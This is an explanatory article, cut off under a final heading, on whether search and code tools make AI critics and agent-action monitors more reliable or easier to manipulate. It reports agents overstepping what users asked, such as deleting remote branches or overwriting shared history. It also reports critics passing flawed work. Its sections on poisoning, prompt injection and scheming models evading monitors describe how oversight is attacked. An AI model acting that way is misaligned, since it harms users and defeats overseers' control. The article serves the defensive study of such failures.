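# Do search, code execution and other tools make AI critics more trustworthy or easier to manipulate?

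## What an AI critic does, and what a tool adds

An AI critic is a model that assesses the work of another model or a person, called the judged party, and returns a verdict, a score or a written critique. Most critics are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and much of the research on them uses the name "LLM-as-a-judge". *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines an evaluation as whatever the model produces when given the material under assessment together with a context, which usually holds instructions and sometimes an earlier conversation. A critic with tools also has search results, documents or the output of a program in its context. Researchers disagree about whether this extra text makes the verdict more reliable or opens it to manipulation.

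### Three uses

Developers use critics to score answers. Often the critic reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, note that these choices are used both to compare models and to train them. Where no program can check an answer automatically, as with medical advice, developers often give the critic a rubric (a list of criteria) and use its score as the reward that a model is trained to increase. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific questions with five different critics, and changing only the critic produced a substantial spread in the trained models' scores. A critic's usefulness also depends on more than its accuracy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*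 (2026), finer rating scales often improved the results of training without consistently making the judgements more accurate.

AI critics also review code, reading a program or a proposed change to one and pointing out faults. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was checking more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). An earlier OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, read only a question and an answer, while the human reviewers it was compared with could run code and look up manuals. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors, but that models reported non-existent bugs much more often than people did.

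AI critics also check facts in public. On the social network X, users can write corrections to posts, called Community Notes, and AI systems now write some of them. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes building one of these systems and reports that X itself runs the six that dominate the programme. Eight AI bots write half of all notes, according to a report listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. An AI-written note, like any other, appears on a post only after enough human raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate.

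### One false claim, with and without a search

FEVER, a public collection of test claims derived from Wikipedia, includes the false claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. A critic that judges from memory is asked to label the claim true or false, and answers from what it learned in training. It will probably get this one right because the holiday is famous, but on an obscure or recent matter it may know nothing and answer anyway. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such critics "passive observers" because they assess how correct an answer looks and cannot check whether it is.

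The party being judged can exploit that. Gu and colleagues collect experiments in which the same irrelevant reply, given to every question, won a high share of comparisons, and in which a lone colon or an opening such as "Thought process:" got a favourable verdict. So a critic can be manipulated even without tools, but its only input while judging is the text it is given. An outsider who wants to mislead it would have to get false material into its training data beforehand.

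*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces how a critic that searches handles the Labor Day claim. The process has five steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

The critic first needs a search query, which in the simplest version is the claim itself. More elaborate versions use claim decomposition, splitting the claim into smaller questions and then searching and checking each one. A query can miss relevant evidence even when no one is trying to manipulate the search. Pavlíček and colleagues give the made-up claim that the founder of a company called Acme was born in France. In their example the founder was born in Alder, and one passage needed to check the claim says that Alder is a French city. Apart from the country, that passage shares no content words with the claim. Whoever words the claim also shapes the query. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026)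 treats manipulating the claim's wording as more practical for an attacker than tampering with evidence, since it requires only the ability to submit a claim.

The next step is retrieval, in which a search program ranks passages against the query and returns the best candidates, at most 40 per search in this system. The decisive passage may be missing from the collection or rank too low to be returned. Anyone who can publish or edit a page in the collection can also put text in front of the critic. Source poisoning means planting false documents where a system will retrieve them. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) also describes a less noticeable method, removing sentences or qualifying phrases from genuine evidence so that the critic has too little information. Nobody had tampered with the Labor Day evidence, and the search returned a sentence stating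 that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.

The system then selects an evidence packet, the set of passages that the critic will read before giving its verdict. Here the limit was eight passages and 16,000 characters. Because the packet is so small, a passage found in a second search can displace one that the argument needed. An outsider's page can also take up space in the packet if it ranks well for the claim.

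The model judges the claim only at this step. It reads the claim and the packet and returns one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information. In this system, only the last counts as an abstention, a verdict that leaves the claim undecided. The model also marks each passage as for or against the claim, with a confidence level, and writes a justification. It can misread a passage, or require an explicit statement where a person would draw the inference. Verdicts can also vary by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran identical requests a second time, the verdict changed on 20 of 293 claims. An attacker can target this step through prompt injection, which is text in retrieved or judged material that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In the Labor Day case, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked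 the passage as refuting it, but then entered "supported" as the verdict.

Last, an ordinary program checks the verdict against fixed rules. A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the model marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". In the Labor Day example, the program found no supporting passage behind a "supported" verdict and replaced it, so the final answer was wrong even though the packet held the complete evidence. The packet also held the complete evidence for most of this critic's other errors when the evidence was easy to find. A rule that rebuilt the verdict from the passage marks would have given the right answer for Labor Day. Validation can also do damage by accident. One rule orders an extra check when a claim reports somebody's words, and it fired on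 a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because the program read "states" as a verb meaning "says". The party being judged chooses the wording, so it has some influence over which checks run.

The search found a sentence that settles the claim, which a model might not have remembered. It also let outsiders influence what the critic retrieved, what it selected and how it judged the claim, which they could not do to the critic that worked from memory.

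### Two kinds of tool

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into evidence tools and verification tools, which it treats as two ends of a spectrum. An evidence tool, such as web search or document lookup, returns text that someone wrote. A verification tool, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, computes a result, and the same input should give the same output each time. The paper studies question-answering models rather than critics.

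Findeis and colleagues built three tools for critics that compare answers: a fact checker that searches the web, and two checkers that run code, one for programs and one for mathematics. The fact checker splits a long answer into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The model decides whether the search results support the fact, and nothing else checks whether those results are true. The program checker runs the program in each answer, may write further tests for it, and passes a conclusion to the critic. No web author influences that result. But a model chooses the tests and interprets the results, so if the tests miss a fault, the conclusion can be poor even though the calculation is exact.

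You et al. instead sort tools by purpose, separating those that collect evidence from those that verify correctness. Under this scheme, a search engine can count as verification and a unit test as evidence collection. The division by output is more useful for studying manipulation because it shows whose words enter the critic's context.

### How researchers measure a critic

One example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose a critic checks 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and it accepts 94 of the true claims and rejects 86 of the false ones.

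Agreement is the share of verdicts that match the reference verdicts. Here it is 180 out of 200, or 90%. When the task is to pick the better of two answers, guessing gives about 50%, so 60% is a weak result. Agreement also depends on where the reference verdicts come from. Gu and colleagues define it against human judgements, but people make mistakes too. Findeis and colleagues planted errors in pairs of long factual answers, and human annotators picked the right answer about 77% of the time, excluding ties.

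A false alarm is a sound item that the critic flags, and a miss is a faulty one that it lets through. The invented critic has a false-alarm rate of 6% (6 of the 100 true claims) and a miss rate of 14%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a critic that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions, uses the same two measures and reports that in practice they trade off against each other. A given false-alarm rate matters more when faults are rare. If the same critic read 10,000 claims of which only 100 were false, it would catch 86 of them and raise 594 false alarms, so about seven in eight of its alarms would be false.

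Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the critic reports an average confidence of 96% and is right 90% of the time, it is overconfident by six percentage points. Averages can hide a poor match, so a stricter test checks each level of confidence separately. For example, about 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence should be correct.

Two further measures describe what happens under attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the outcome it wanted. The system fail rate is the share of previously correct verdicts that an attack turns into any wrong verdict. In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate both over claims that the critic had judged correctly before the attack, and their attacker wants to reverse the verdict. If an attacker targets all 180 correct verdicts, reverses 45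 and turns another 27 into "not enough information", the attack success rate is 45 out of 180, or 25%, and the system fail rate is 72 out of 180, or 40%. Both rates describe one particular attack, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, may do better.

### Two meanings of "trustworthy"

Calling a critic trustworthy can mean that it is right on ordinary material or that it stays right when someone is trying to mislead it. Agreement, false alarms, misses and calibration usually measure performance on ordinary material, while the attack success rate and the system fail rate measure resistance to deception. Gu and colleagues separate the two in their survey. They treat a critic's preference for longer answers, or for answers full of figures and citations, as a bias that appears in naturally occurring text, and they discuss deliberately crafted inputs under a separate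 heading.

Much of the dispute about tools comes from treating these as the same thing. The invented critic is right on 90% of claims that nobody has interfered with. If the attack above reached every claim, the critic would be right on 108 of the 200, or 54%. A developer who expects no attackers and one who expects many could both quote accurate figures for this critic and disagree about whether to use it.

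There are three main positions on whether tools help a critic. Findeis and colleagues take the view that a critic needs outside checks, because its own knowledge and its preference for good writing are unreliable guides to whether a statement is true or a program works. Anthropic, in its monitor for coding agents, keeps both tool results and the agent's own explanations away from the critic, because either can contain text that sways its verdict. Experiments by Xuan and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the kind of tool, since web search made models more overconfident and running code made them less so.

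## The case for tools: outside checks correct what a model cannot know

An AI critic and the model it judges have usually learned from much the same text, and often they are the same model with different instructions. If that model never learned a fact, or learned it wrongly, it will make a mistake when it writes an answer and miss the same mistake when it checks one. More careful reasoning does not supply the missing fact, but searching the web or running a program may, because the result does not depend on what the model remembers.

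*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) describes a model that was asked who sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half* and answered Erica Campbell. Critics working from memory accepted the answer, but a critic with web search found that the singer was Melonie Daniels and rejected it. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calls failures like those of the critics without search silent, because the critic gives no sign that its verdict is unreliable.

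The argument also applies to biases. If a critic is biased toward text that resembles its own, it will favour a fluent wrong answer from a similar model, and it cannot detect the bias. The result of a search or a program run does not depend on that bias.

A critic can still be useful when it shares an origin with the model it reviews. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 tasks, and 71.6% of them passed. The rate rose to 84.5% after GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, and to 89.7% after Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them. Self-review therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement that came from review by a different company's model. Claude Opus 4.7 was also the better programmer, scoring 91.4% on its own, so its advantage as a reviewer may come from skill rather than from having different blind spots. Many errors are slips that a model can catch on a second look,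 so the argument for tools concerns the errors it would still miss.

### A critic that chooses its tools

Researchers began to build such checks in 2023. CRITIC, by Gou and colleagues, lets a model test its own draft with outside tools and revise it, which improved question answering and programming and reduced toxic output. Themis, by Li and colleagues, is a reward model, a critic whose scores are used to train other models, and it can call a code interpreter and a web search. It requires a special architecture and its own training, so developers cannot add it to a commercial model that they reach only through a company's servers. Its code tool also needs ready-made tests for each program, which ordinary collections of answer pairs lack. When Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their own test pairs, its agreement was between 48% and 49.5%, no better than guessing, though they say their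 set-up may be at fault. They adapted their own fact checker from SAFE, a 2024 method by Wei and colleagues that sometimes did better than non-expert human annotators.

Findeis and colleagues added a step that decides whether to use tools at all. A model first answers a fixed set of questions about each of the two answers, such as whether running code might help, and a tool runs only if the replies call for it. If no tool suits either answer, the pair goes to an ordinary critic that works from memory. If a tool suits only one of them, the system chooses at random between that critic and the tool route. The fact checker can search up to three times for each fact. At the end, a model reads the question, both answers and all the tool results, then names the better answer and gives its reasons. Even a program's output therefore affects the verdict only through that model's judgment.

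These steps proved necessary. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without these steps, agreement did not noticeably improve on any of four test sets. With the more elaborate of two prompts, the model also often failed to follow the required output format, which left replies without a usable verdict.

The critics in these experiments ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models have more knowledge and use tools better, so the effects may be larger or smaller for a critic built today.

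### Facts

Findeis and colleagues took 100 pairs of long factual answers and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. With a simple instruction to pick the better text, GPT-4o agreed with the reference verdict on 63% of pairs from memory and 81% with tools. With a stronger prompt, which gave longer instructions and had the model write its own answer before comparing the two, it reached 78% from memory and 80% with tools. The stronger prompt alone thus delivered 15 of the 18 points that tools had added. GPT-4o apparently had most of the relevant facts in memory but failed to use them under the simple prompt.

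People planted these errors, so the critic was not especially likely to make the same ones. In 2026, Badshah and colleagues tested critics on mistakes that models make on their own. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, answered 2,000 questions from each of four public collections. Four small critics marked every answer right or wrong, first from memory and then with the top three web results for the question. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts without and with the search results.

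| Model that answered | Critic | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 79 | 52 → 71 | 47 → 84 | 54 → 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 71 → 84 | 54 → 79 | 44 → 88 | 58 → 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 86 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 82 | 63 → 78 | 68 → 88 | 68 → 78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-4B | 75 → 81 | 62 → 69 | 60 → 75 | 63 → 68 |
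| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B | 78 → 81 | 63 → 71 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 82 | 64 → 72 | 66 → 77 | 67 → 72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 78 | 63 → 70 | 64 → 77 | 64 → 68 |

Accuracy rose in all 32 comparisons, by 3 to 44 points. Search helped most on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and works, and least on TriviaQA, where the critics were most accurate without search. The largest gains came when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, with accuracy rising from 54% to 79% on Natural Questions and from 44% to 88% on PopQA. Llama-3.1-8B, a similarly sized model from another company, started at 68% on the same PopQA answers. With search, the four critics scored within four points of each other on that set, compared with 24 points apart without it. The argument for tools predicts this narrowing, since critics that have memorized different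 facts can all look up the ones they lack.

The gains were smaller for answers from the larger model, averaging about 8 points against 18, presumably because its mistakes are harder to spot. The reference verdicts are also imperfect, because a model with 7 billion parameters, not a person, decided which answers were right by comparing them with the reference answers. The questions come from well-known public collections, so a search engine is likely to find a page with the answer, but there may be no such page for a claim about yesterday's news or a private company. Badshah and colleagues' full method searches only when the critic is unsure.

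TALE, which the same researchers renamed SAGE in 2026, searches repeatedly. It bases its first query on the question alone, so the wording of the answer being judged cannot influence that query. The critic summarises the top three results, notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing, and writes a new query. After three rounds it gives a verdict. Badshah and colleagues measured how well these verdicts matched the majority view of three human annotators using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several sources, kappa rose from 0.38 without tools to 0.70 with them. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, it rose from 0.38 to 0.91.

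The critics without tools mostly erred by approving too many answers. GPT-3.5 approved 86% of its own HotpotQA answers when working from memory and 50% when it could search. Only 34% of the answers matched the reference word for word, though that count leaves out valid paraphrases. Each TALE verdict cost about $0.002 and took 27 seconds. A fourth round of searching made the verdicts worse, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant text accumulating in the critic's context.

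### Code and mathematics

The right test can show that a program fails, whereas there may be no web page that exposes a factual error. Findeis and colleagues took 310 competition programming problems and paired a correct solution to each with a faulty one by GPT-4. Critics without tools did worse than a coin toss, choosing the correct program in only 26% to 42% of pairs. The correct solutions came from an existing collection and differed slightly in style from GPT-4's, so the critics may have been favouring code that looked like their own. With tools, accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for GPT-3.5 and from 38% to 72% for GPT-4o with the strong prompt. Some of that improvement came from removing a harmful preference. GPT-4o's 34-point gain left it 22 points above a coin toss, and it still chose the faulty program in more than a quarter of pairs.

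This is the clearest case of a shared bias in these experiments. The strong prompt, which had nearly closed the gap on factual answers, did not help here. A model can sometimes recall a date if it is told to try, but it cannot reliably predict what a long program will do just by reading it.

Results in mathematics were mixed. One test set consisted of 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, each with the correct solution and GPT-4o's wrong one. Tool-using critics reached only about 56% agreement with the reference answers, and all of them did worse than the strong prompt without tools. On a second set of 483 problems, tools raised agreement from 75% to 93% with the simple prompt and from 88% to 93% with the strong one. The first set may be hard because Findeis and colleagues chose problems that GPT-4o had failed. If a model misunderstands a word problem, it will write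 a program for the wrong calculation. Two of the 116 reference answers were also wrong, and in both cases the tool-using critics were marked down for consistently preferring the right answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained critics to run code instead of only giving them the option. Their critic, TIR-Judge, reasons in words, writes a short Python program, reads the output and continues. One test compared two letters that were supposed to be written entirely in capitals and contain at least 40 Os. Qwen3-8B, the untrained model, counted 23 and 20 without running code, then preferred the second letter because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 and found that the second letter was not all in capitals, so TIR-Judge chose the first.

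The training method is reinforcement learning. The critic makes several attempts at the same judgement, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × V)

where C is 1 if the verdict matches the reference and 0 if it does not. V is 1 if the reply has the required format and any code ran without errors, in no more than three runs, and otherwise 0. A correct verdict with clean code earns 1, and a correct verdict with faulty code earns 0.1. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the code. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, V is 1 only if the critic runs no code at all, which teaches it when to leave the tool alone.

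Xu and colleagues trained their critic on about 26,000 sets of answers with known preferences. One version, TIR-Judge-Zero, learns without examples from a stronger model. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the critic makes four attempts at each question, and the researchers keep one correct attempt, preferring those with short reasoning or few program runs. They train the original model on these attempts, apply reinforcement learning again and repeat the cycle. The next table shows TIR-Judge-Zero's accuracy on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, when it compares two answers and when it scores each answer separately.

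| Model and task | No tool | Tool, untrained | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, comparing two answers | 60.4% | 60.8% | 76.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, comparing two answers | 65.5% | 65.7% | 75.7% |
| 4 billion parameters, scoring one at a time | 60.6% | 59.1% | 69.8% |
| 8 billion parameters, scoring one at a time | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |

Small models gained almost nothing from a code interpreter they had not learned to use, and did worse when scoring one answer at a time. Findeis and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave GPT-4o tools without guidance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, improved from 74.8% to 78.0% on comparisons without extra training, but fell from 93.4% to 90.1% on a more general benchmark.

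Training alone could account for some of the improvement in the last column, since practice at judging would help even a critic that never runs code. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained another critic on the same data with code execution switched off. The critic with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and on checking whether an answer followed instructions, while the one without it did slightly better on chat and safety. The advantage is also limited to questions that computation can help answer. On a benchmark where the critic picks the best of several answers, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84% on mathematics, against 75% for the much larger Claude Opus 4, but 65% on factual accuracy, against 83% for Opus.

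### When the tool does not fit the task

A tool can also make a good critic worse. On simple programming problems, GPT-4-class critics without tools agreed with the reference more than 97% of the time. Adding the tools built by Findeis and colleagues lowered that agreement by up to 9 points. They suspect that the code interpreter added noise. When a critic makes so few errors, even a tool that rarely misleads it can introduce more errors than it fixes. On short factual questions, though, the tools helped a little even though the critics were already accurate.

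On general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for, the system fell back on the ordinary critic 74% of the time, and agreement dropped by about 2 points at most. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the errors that remained after a tool had run. In 9, the system had chosen the wrong tool, and in 18, the critic was wrong both with and without tools; 6 cases were in both groups. In a typical error, the system fact-checked two answers to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have preferred the one that refused. Such errors show that an accurate check can be irrelevant to the right verdict. The 30 cases can't be used to estimate how often a search misleads a critic about facts, because they come from tasks outside the tools' purpose.

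### Checking what an agent has done

Critics increasingly judge agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Even a well-trained critic needs tools for this, because it cannot learn from training which files are in a folder now. The agent's own account may be wrong, and the critic can find out only by checking the computer itself.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests critics on 516 recorded attempts at 155 tasks in web search, file and database management, and office document editing. On the search tasks, the critic could browse the web. For the other tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions so that the critic could inspect the files, database or document as the agent had left them. They scored critics with F1, which is high only if the critic passes most of the sound work and most of what it passes is sound. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's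 score from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. That put DeepSeek ahead of the best critic without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.

The gains varied widely between tasks. GPT-5-mini rose by 31 points on presentations, where a critic can learn little about the finished slides from an agent's record of clicks, but by only 2 on databases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70 to 63 on file tasks when it had tools. On searches that require many steps, DeepSeek approved much more of the work when it had web access, including more of the work that was wrong. Its false-alarm rate fell from 49% to 17%, but its miss rate rose from 21% to 36%. A developer who mainly wants to stop bad answers might prefer the version without tools for that task, even though its F1 is 19 points lower.

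Critics with tools still needed judgement. In every type of task, about three quarters or more of DeepSeek's errors came after it had called suitable tools, when it misread their output or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. In one case the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but left one copy of each behind. The critic compared the files, worked out that the instruction covered every copy, and passed the attempt anyway because it found the agent's interpretation defensible.

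### A code reviewer in daily use

OpenAI's code reviewer can both look things up and run code. Earlier systems mostly saw only the lines a programmer had changed, with perhaps a little of the surrounding text. This is fast, but the reviewer can miss a change that breaks a distant part of the program. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository (the project's full collection of code) and the ability to run it. The reviewer then found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which is unusual because finding more problems normally means raising more false alarms. Further training for code review improved it again. Because the reviewer gained repository access and code execution together, the comparison does not separate their effects.

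Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some faults in order to keep false alarms low, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to report the findings that maximise this value:

P(correct) × C(saved) − C(human verification) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

The formula's first term is the chance that the finding is right times the loss it would prevent. The formula then subtracts the effort of having a person check the finding, which is needed either way, and the chance that the finding is wrong times the damage a false alarm does. Suppose reporting a real bug saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes a further 20. A finding is then worth reporting if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. If the possible saving is only 15 minutes, the chance must exceed about 86%. Even a correct remark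 about a spelling mistake in someone's private notes can have negative value, because reading it is more trouble than the mistake. Tools can increase the value of reporting by letting the reviewer test a suspicion first, which makes a reported finding more likely to be correct.

False alarms matter less when a critic is used to train a model, because no person has to read its complaints. OpenAI therefore lets such critics be oversensitive. A training critic can also receive extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer in daily use often has to guess what the programmer intended.

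In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% led to a code change, against 53% of comments on changes by people. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, and OpenAI saw fewer accepted changes that later needed a bug fix. These figures come from OpenAI, which makes the reviewer, and none of them compares it with a version without tools. A programmer may also change code because a comment is plausible or easy to satisfy, so the 46% and 53% do not measure how often the reviewer is right.

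Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model, so they can be used to test the worry that a critic shares the writer's gaps. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and counted how many known problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems, which supports their view that finding a fault can take less computation than writing correct code. It consistently found more of the known problems in code by people than in code by Codex, and its performance fell more on Codex's code when its computation was cut. This is what one would expect if the reviewer shared the writer's blind spots, but it isn't proof, because the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty. OpenAI also watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, and so far the reviewer's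 comments have remained similarly useful on code by people and code by Codex.

Software documentation seems useful to a code reviewer, since a manual can settle whether a function accepts a certain input, but controlled tests of critics with and without it are hard to find. Repositories often contain documentation, but Trębacz and colleagues did not measure its effect separately. The nearest comparison is *When More Retrieval Hurts* (2025), which gave a model earlier reviews of similar code rather than documentation. With these, a larger share of the model's own reviews were useful. The earlier reviews also affected which faults it looked for. For example, if one complained of redundant synchronisation, the model became more likely to raise that issue in the new code.

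## The case for keeping retrieved text away from critics

Nobody wrote those earlier reviews to influence the model, but an attacker can plant text on a web page or in a code repository for a critic's tools to find. The more sources the critic reads, the more people could do this. In their survey, You and colleagues warn that access to search engines, databases and code execution gives a critic a larger attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can interfere. Training another model on the critic's scores can also reinforce the critic's errors.

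The security argument is that a web page cannot directly change a critic's verdict if the critic never reads it, however persuasive the page is. Filtering the text or training the critic to resist manipulation gives weaker protection, because either can fail on an attack that nobody anticipated. The page can still affect the verdict indirectly if the party being judged reads it and acts on it, since the page then shapes the work that the critic must judge.

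### A monitor that reads only requests and actions

Anthropic built an isolated critic for Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code used to ask permission before most of these actions, but users approved 93% of the requests and paid less attention over time. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, a second model called the classifier allows or blocks actions instead. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, where the agent tries to help but does more than the user would approve. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

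The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and requests the agent issues. Anthropic removes all of the agent's prose, because the agent could use it to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes all tool results, such as file contents, web pages and command output, because hostile instructions usually arrive there. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside web address "for validation" and the agent tries to do so, the classifier does not see the file, but it can see that the user did not ask for this.

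Anthropic also tested a classifier that saw the agent's messages and the tool results, which performed worse on a test set of overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's own account less influence over the decision. It did not publish the size of the drop, and because it added both kinds of text together, the test does not show whether tool results alone would hurt performance. A classifier that saw none of this text and no user messages had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

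The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reads the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured false alarms on actions from its own employees' work, and misses on two sets of dangerous actions.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
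|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Tool results would probably not have prevented these errors, because the classifier could already see the request and the action.

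People did much worse than auto mode in a later comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan by November 2026.

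Google made a similar choice for the agent in its Chrome browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic" that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot mislead it directly. Parker accepts that this critic has less context but argues that its job is simpler, because it only has to approve or reject an action.

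Both companies chose isolation only for critics that decide whether an agent's action may go ahead. Neither claims that critics in general should work without tools, and OpenAI considers it necessary for a code reviewer to have access to the whole repository and be able to run code.

Isolation also makes the text a critic still sees more important. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode by prompting the agent to propose particular actions and recording the classifier's decisions. When the prompt was in the user's message, auto mode allowed every action tested. This is partly intended, since users are entitled to authorise risky actions. But a user who pastes in instructions from a web page may give them the same authority. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. In a shared project, other contributors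 may be able to edit that file.

### A monitor that also reads tool results

OpenAI released a comparable monitor for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When an action would exceed those limits, a separate model decides whether to allow it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

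OpenAI's reviewer sees much of what Anthropic removes. According to the feature's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer usually receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the proposed action. It can also look up missing information with read-only tools, though it rarely does. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning.

Trębacz and colleagues report recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer blocks. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions. On synthetic prompt injections, it was 99.3% for attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the researchers included other categories, such as destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say that when the reviewer allowed these other attacks, it was mostly because they were not serious enough, and that OpenAI's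 researchers often agreed. Recall was 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, which uses whole recorded attempts. An attempt counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it.

The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Its false-alarm rate would be 0.9% if those users were always right. But users approve almost everything, so their approval is a weak standard.

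OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate on overeager actions is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI generated its cases artificially and Anthropic collected them from real sessions. The monitors also use different models and review different sets of actions. These two figures therefore do not show whether reading tool results helps or harms a monitor. The 99.3% figure does show that a critic can read hostile text and still reject the action it leads to, at least when the attacker has not adapted to that critic.

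OpenAI's own human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. They also say it should not be relied on against scheming, where a model strategically hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not check. Removing the agent's explanations, as Anthropic does, makes it harder to disguise a harmful request but does not help with actions that bypass the reviewer.

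Anthropic later commissioned a test in which prompt injections succeeded in none of 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and in 5.83% of attempts against an OpenAI model with Auto-review. Claude models with no monitor were also almost immune, so the gap between the two products mostly reflects the agents rather than their monitors.

### When the request and the action are not enough

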